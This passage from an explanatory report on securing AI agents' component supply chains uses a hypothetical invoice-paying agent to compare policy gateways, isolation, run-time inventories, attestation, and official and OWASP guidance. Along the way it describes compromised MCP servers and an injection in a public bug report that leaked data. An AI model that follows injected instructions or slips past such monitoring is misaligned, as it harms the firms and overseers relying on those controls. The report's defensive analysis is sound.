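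A gateway that considered only the agent's permissions would approve all of this. It could stop the insider by also checking the requester's rights. The procurement case is harder, because text from many sources mixes in the model's context and the gateway can't reliably determine which source prompted a call. For transfers, the firm should therefore rely on facts the gateway can look up itself, such as the account number in the approved purchase order. The gateway should read this number directly from the accounting database, because a compromised ledger server could supply a false one.

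The gateway can inspect each call and its result, but not what the server does in between, so it would miss secret copying. The gateway is also a component and may hold the credentials for every server behind it, so it too needs to be pinned and reviewed. If it can't load its rules, it should refuse calls. The agencies similarly recommend that agents stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain.

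### Limiting what a component can reach

Isolation assumes that a check will fail one day and reduces what happens then. It follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its job requires. For the ledger server, the difference between ordinary access and necessary access is large:

| | If the clerk's computer simply starts it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
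| Files | Everything the clerk can open | Its own directory, without permission to change it |
| Network | Any address | The accounting database |
| Database | Often everything the clerk can see and edit | Permission to read purchase orders |
| Credentials | Any key or password stored on the computer | One database password that expires |

If the ledger server had loaded one of the malicious LiteLLM releases from March under these limits, its code would still have run, but it would have found only one short-lived password and had no way to send it out.

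Launchers such as `uvx` complicate this because they need the internet to fetch packages. The firm can instead install the server from its lock file on a connected machine, then run the result without a connection. Containers are a common way to do this. Velida's agent runs in one, under an account without administrator rights, and the image leaves out the tools used to build it.

Some servers need wide access to be useful. Those in Corelight's lab, for example, needed connections to the firewall and other management systems. Accounts with read-only access to settings would have been a reasonable compromise for tasks that only involved looking things up. Isolation also doesn't prevent false answers. If a compromised ledger server reports a purchase order for €90,000 instead of €9,000, the false figure passes through the one connection that the firm deliberately left open.

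The firm can limit what the agent may ask of the bank's computers, even though it can't isolate them. The bank could issue a credential that only lets the agent prepare transfers, up to a daily maximum, and leave a member of staff to release them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for high-impact actions, and say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. They also advise running agents without write access to the logs, which makes it harder for a compromised component to erase evidence.

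### Inventories made while the agent runs

All these checks compare a component with a record, so the firm has to know which components its agent used. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a program's components, usually in one of the standard formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. Developers typically generate it when they build the program.

Suppose the supplier of the firm's host application generates an inventory on Monday. On Tuesday the launcher picks the ledger server's dependencies, on Wednesday a skill installs a PDF library, and on Thursday the model finds a currency converter and connects to it. Monday's inventory still accurately lists what the supplier built, but it contains none of the components added later.

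Many inventories are incomplete even for ordinary software. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, by Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, cites a review of 50 open-source bills of materials in which two fifths lacked package versions and none met a US government agency's minimum requirements. Without a version, a firm can't tell whether a published flaw affects its copy.

A run-time inventory adds an entry each time the agent loads or contacts a component. A useful entry for the ledger server would give the time, the invoice the agent was working on, the server's full name and version, the digests of its files and tool definitions, and whether the settings, a skill or the model selected it. For the bank's payments server, the code digest field would be blank, but recording the blank is still useful because it shows an investigator that the evidence doesn't cover that server's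 code.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that would add model weights, training data, system prompts, and the initial contents of an agent's memory to the usual inventory. It would also include MCP servers, because they can insert instructions into the model's context. So far the proposal is only a specification, with no working tool or backing from a standards body.

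An agent can gain power while its model, code and dependencies stay the same, for instance when somebody gives it a broader credential or removes an approval step. Even a complete list of components would not show this change, which *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) calls authority drift. The paper proposes keeping a versioned record of what the agent is allowed to do. If the bank raised the invoice agent's daily limit from €10,000 to €100,000, no digest would change, but comparing the records from before and after would show the increase.

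Recording components as they load uses some computing power. In *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of each job at the start, after the program had resolved its dependencies, and just before it wrote its output. They also ran a monitor during the job. The system used about 4% of processor time and less than 300 megabytes of memory. When they switched off the monitor, the inventory left out dependencies that the program loaded late.

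These numbers come from statistical jobs such as logistic regression, not from agents built on language models. The "agents" in the title are monitoring modules that follow fixed rules, and the one called MCP is a "Model-Container Profiler", unrelated to the Model Context Protocol. The system also doesn't stop a job when it finds a flaw, a feature the researchers leave for later work.

Two scans of the same project disagreed, an incidental result that may be more useful to the firm. One scan reported a flaw in the machine-learning library `torch` and the other reported nothing, because they had examined different sets of packages. A launcher keeps the ledger server's packages in a private environment, so an administrator who scans the project's folder could easily get a clean report that doesn't cover those packages.

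### What the May 2026 study tested

The most detailed test of run-time inventories for agents, published by Radanliev and colleagues in May 2026, covers known flaws rather than swapped components. A conventional scanner warns whenever an inventory contains a package with a published flaw. The researchers' system warns only if the component is present, the agent used it during the run, and the surrounding restrictions would let an attack succeed. If the ledger server includes an old web library but has no route to the internet, the system doesn't warn about a flaw that requires an outgoing connection.

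They tried this on about 10,000 component entries, of which 62% came from real software and the rest from artificial dependency lists:

| | Matching packages to known flaws | With run-time evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that were correct | 71% | 96% |
| Exploitable flaws found | 88% | 92% |

Monitoring added 8.4% overhead on average, rising from about 6% with 50 components to about 9% with 5,000. Adding models, prompts and tools to the inventory changed the verdict in 31% of the cases that involved these AI-specific parts.

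The accuracy figures are much weaker evidence than they look. No independent list of exploitable flaws exists for these systems, so the researchers wrote their own rules to decide which flaws were exploitable and scored the results against them. Their system uses the same run-time evidence as the rules, which gives it an advantage over a scanner without that evidence. They acknowledge the overlap and present the results as a sign of feasibility. The numbers are also hard to reconcile, because only 41% of the labelled cases counted as exploitable, so a scanner that warned about every match would have been right 41% of the time, not 71%.

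Missing data is a more practical problem. When the researchers deleted 10% to 30% of the monitoring events, their rules tended to classify a flaw as harmless if the evidence for it was missing. They call this conservative, and it does reduce false alarms. But it is the wrong default for a firm that wants to know about dangers, because a broken monitor would make the agent look safer. The firm should treat a gap in the record as a reason to investigate.

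The study doesn't show how well such a system would catch a substituted component. The system looks for flaws already listed in public databases, but the malicious LiteLLM release was minutes old when it reached FutureSearch's developer, so the system would have had nothing to match it with.

### What official and community guidance asks for

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, contains more than a hundred recommended practices. Besides those above, the agencies ask organisations to:

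- restrict agents to an allow list of tools and versions, and verify it regularly
- ask for a software bill of materials when buying an agent
- log which tools the agent uses, in a form that people can read
- prevent agents from changing their own privileges
- require agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected code

Of the recommendations, the allow list most directly addresses substituted components, but it needs lock files as well as version numbers to cover dependencies. The word "regularly" also doesn't specify an interval, while a digest comparison can run at every start. Proof of the running code is the strongest recommendation, but it depends on remote attestation, which few outside services offer.

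The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying suppliers is risky and sensitive, so a firm that followed this advice literally would let the agent match invoices to purchase orders and leave the transfers to the clerk. The firm would lose some convenience, but the matching is probably most of the work.

OWASP (2025) published its list of the ten main risks for agents on 9 December 2025, after consulting more than 100 experts. The supply chain entry, ASI04, covers third-party tools, models, agents and similar components that may be "malicious, compromised, or tampered with in transit". According to Velida, the entry contains nine controls, including signing prompts and tool definitions, automatically rejecting unverified packages, and rechecking signatures, hashes and inventories at run time. OWASP is more precise about pinning than the agencies, because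 it asks for content hashes rather than versions.

OWASP's choice of example is less precise. When it announced the list, it illustrated ASI04 with the GitHub MCP case. The early draft attributes that leak to hidden instructions in a malicious tool's metadata, but the instructions were in a public bug report, and every component was genuine. A firm that signed, pinned and rechecked every component would have suffered the same leak. The case calls for limits on how tools work together, and a reader who takes it as a supply-chain failure could buy the wrong protection.

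There is little evidence of how many organisations follow either document. OWASP reports that its proposed naming service for agents runs in production at GoDaddy, and that Amazon and Microsoft refer to its work on threats. This shows interest from large companies, but not how many agents have their components checked before they run.

### Swapped components under the EU AI Act

Swapping a component in a high-risk AI system might count as a "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act, which would require a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after the system reaches the market or enters service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

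Swapping a component can meet this definition, but a difference in bytes isn't enough. A monthly library update that the provider planned and tested for is not a substantial modification. An unplanned change of model that makes the system less accurate than the Act requires could be one. So could a new partner agent that turns a tool for checking suppliers into one for assessing people's creditworthiness. Under Article 25, a firm that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties, which should make it careful about adding servers on its own initiative.

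The invoice agent probably falls outside these rules, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include paying companies' invoices. The list does include judging individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud. It also includes screening job applicants, so an agent that did this would be on the list even if it had similar components.

For systems that the rules do cover, nobody can apply the legal test until somebody notices the change. Article 12 helps a little by requiring high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, partly to identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. It doesn't expressly require those logs to contain component digests, but a provider that recorded them could show much more easily which system it had assessed and which one was running.

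### Which safeguards cover which points

The table below applies the main safeguards to the six points where the reviewed and executed components can differ. "Prevented" means a different component cannot run without a new approval. "Detected" means it can run but leaves evidence that someone would have to check to notice the difference. "Limited" means fewer people can cause the difference or the difference can do less harm. Each row assumes that the firm enforces the safeguard outside the model and applies it to everything the model can reach.

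Of the measures in the table, only remote attestation prevents a change to the component behind a service address, and only if the operator offers it. None of them prevents a partner agent from calling further components of its own.

| Safeguard | Request to name | Name to version | Version to bytes | Bytes to dependencies | Address to code | Component to further components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
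| Short allow list of full names | Limited | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Tool fixed in the host's code | Prevented | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Stored digest of tool definitions | Limited | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Signature and provenance of the package | Untouched | Limited | Limited | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
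| Digest of the package | Untouched | Prevented | Prevented | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Lock file with digests | Untouched | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Untouched | Untouched |
| Run-time inventory with digests | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected | Untouched | Detected on the firm's own machines |
| Policy check at each call | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited |
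| Isolation and least privilege | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Remote attestation | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Prevented | Untouched |
| Contract, notices and repeated tests | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Detected in part | Detected in part |
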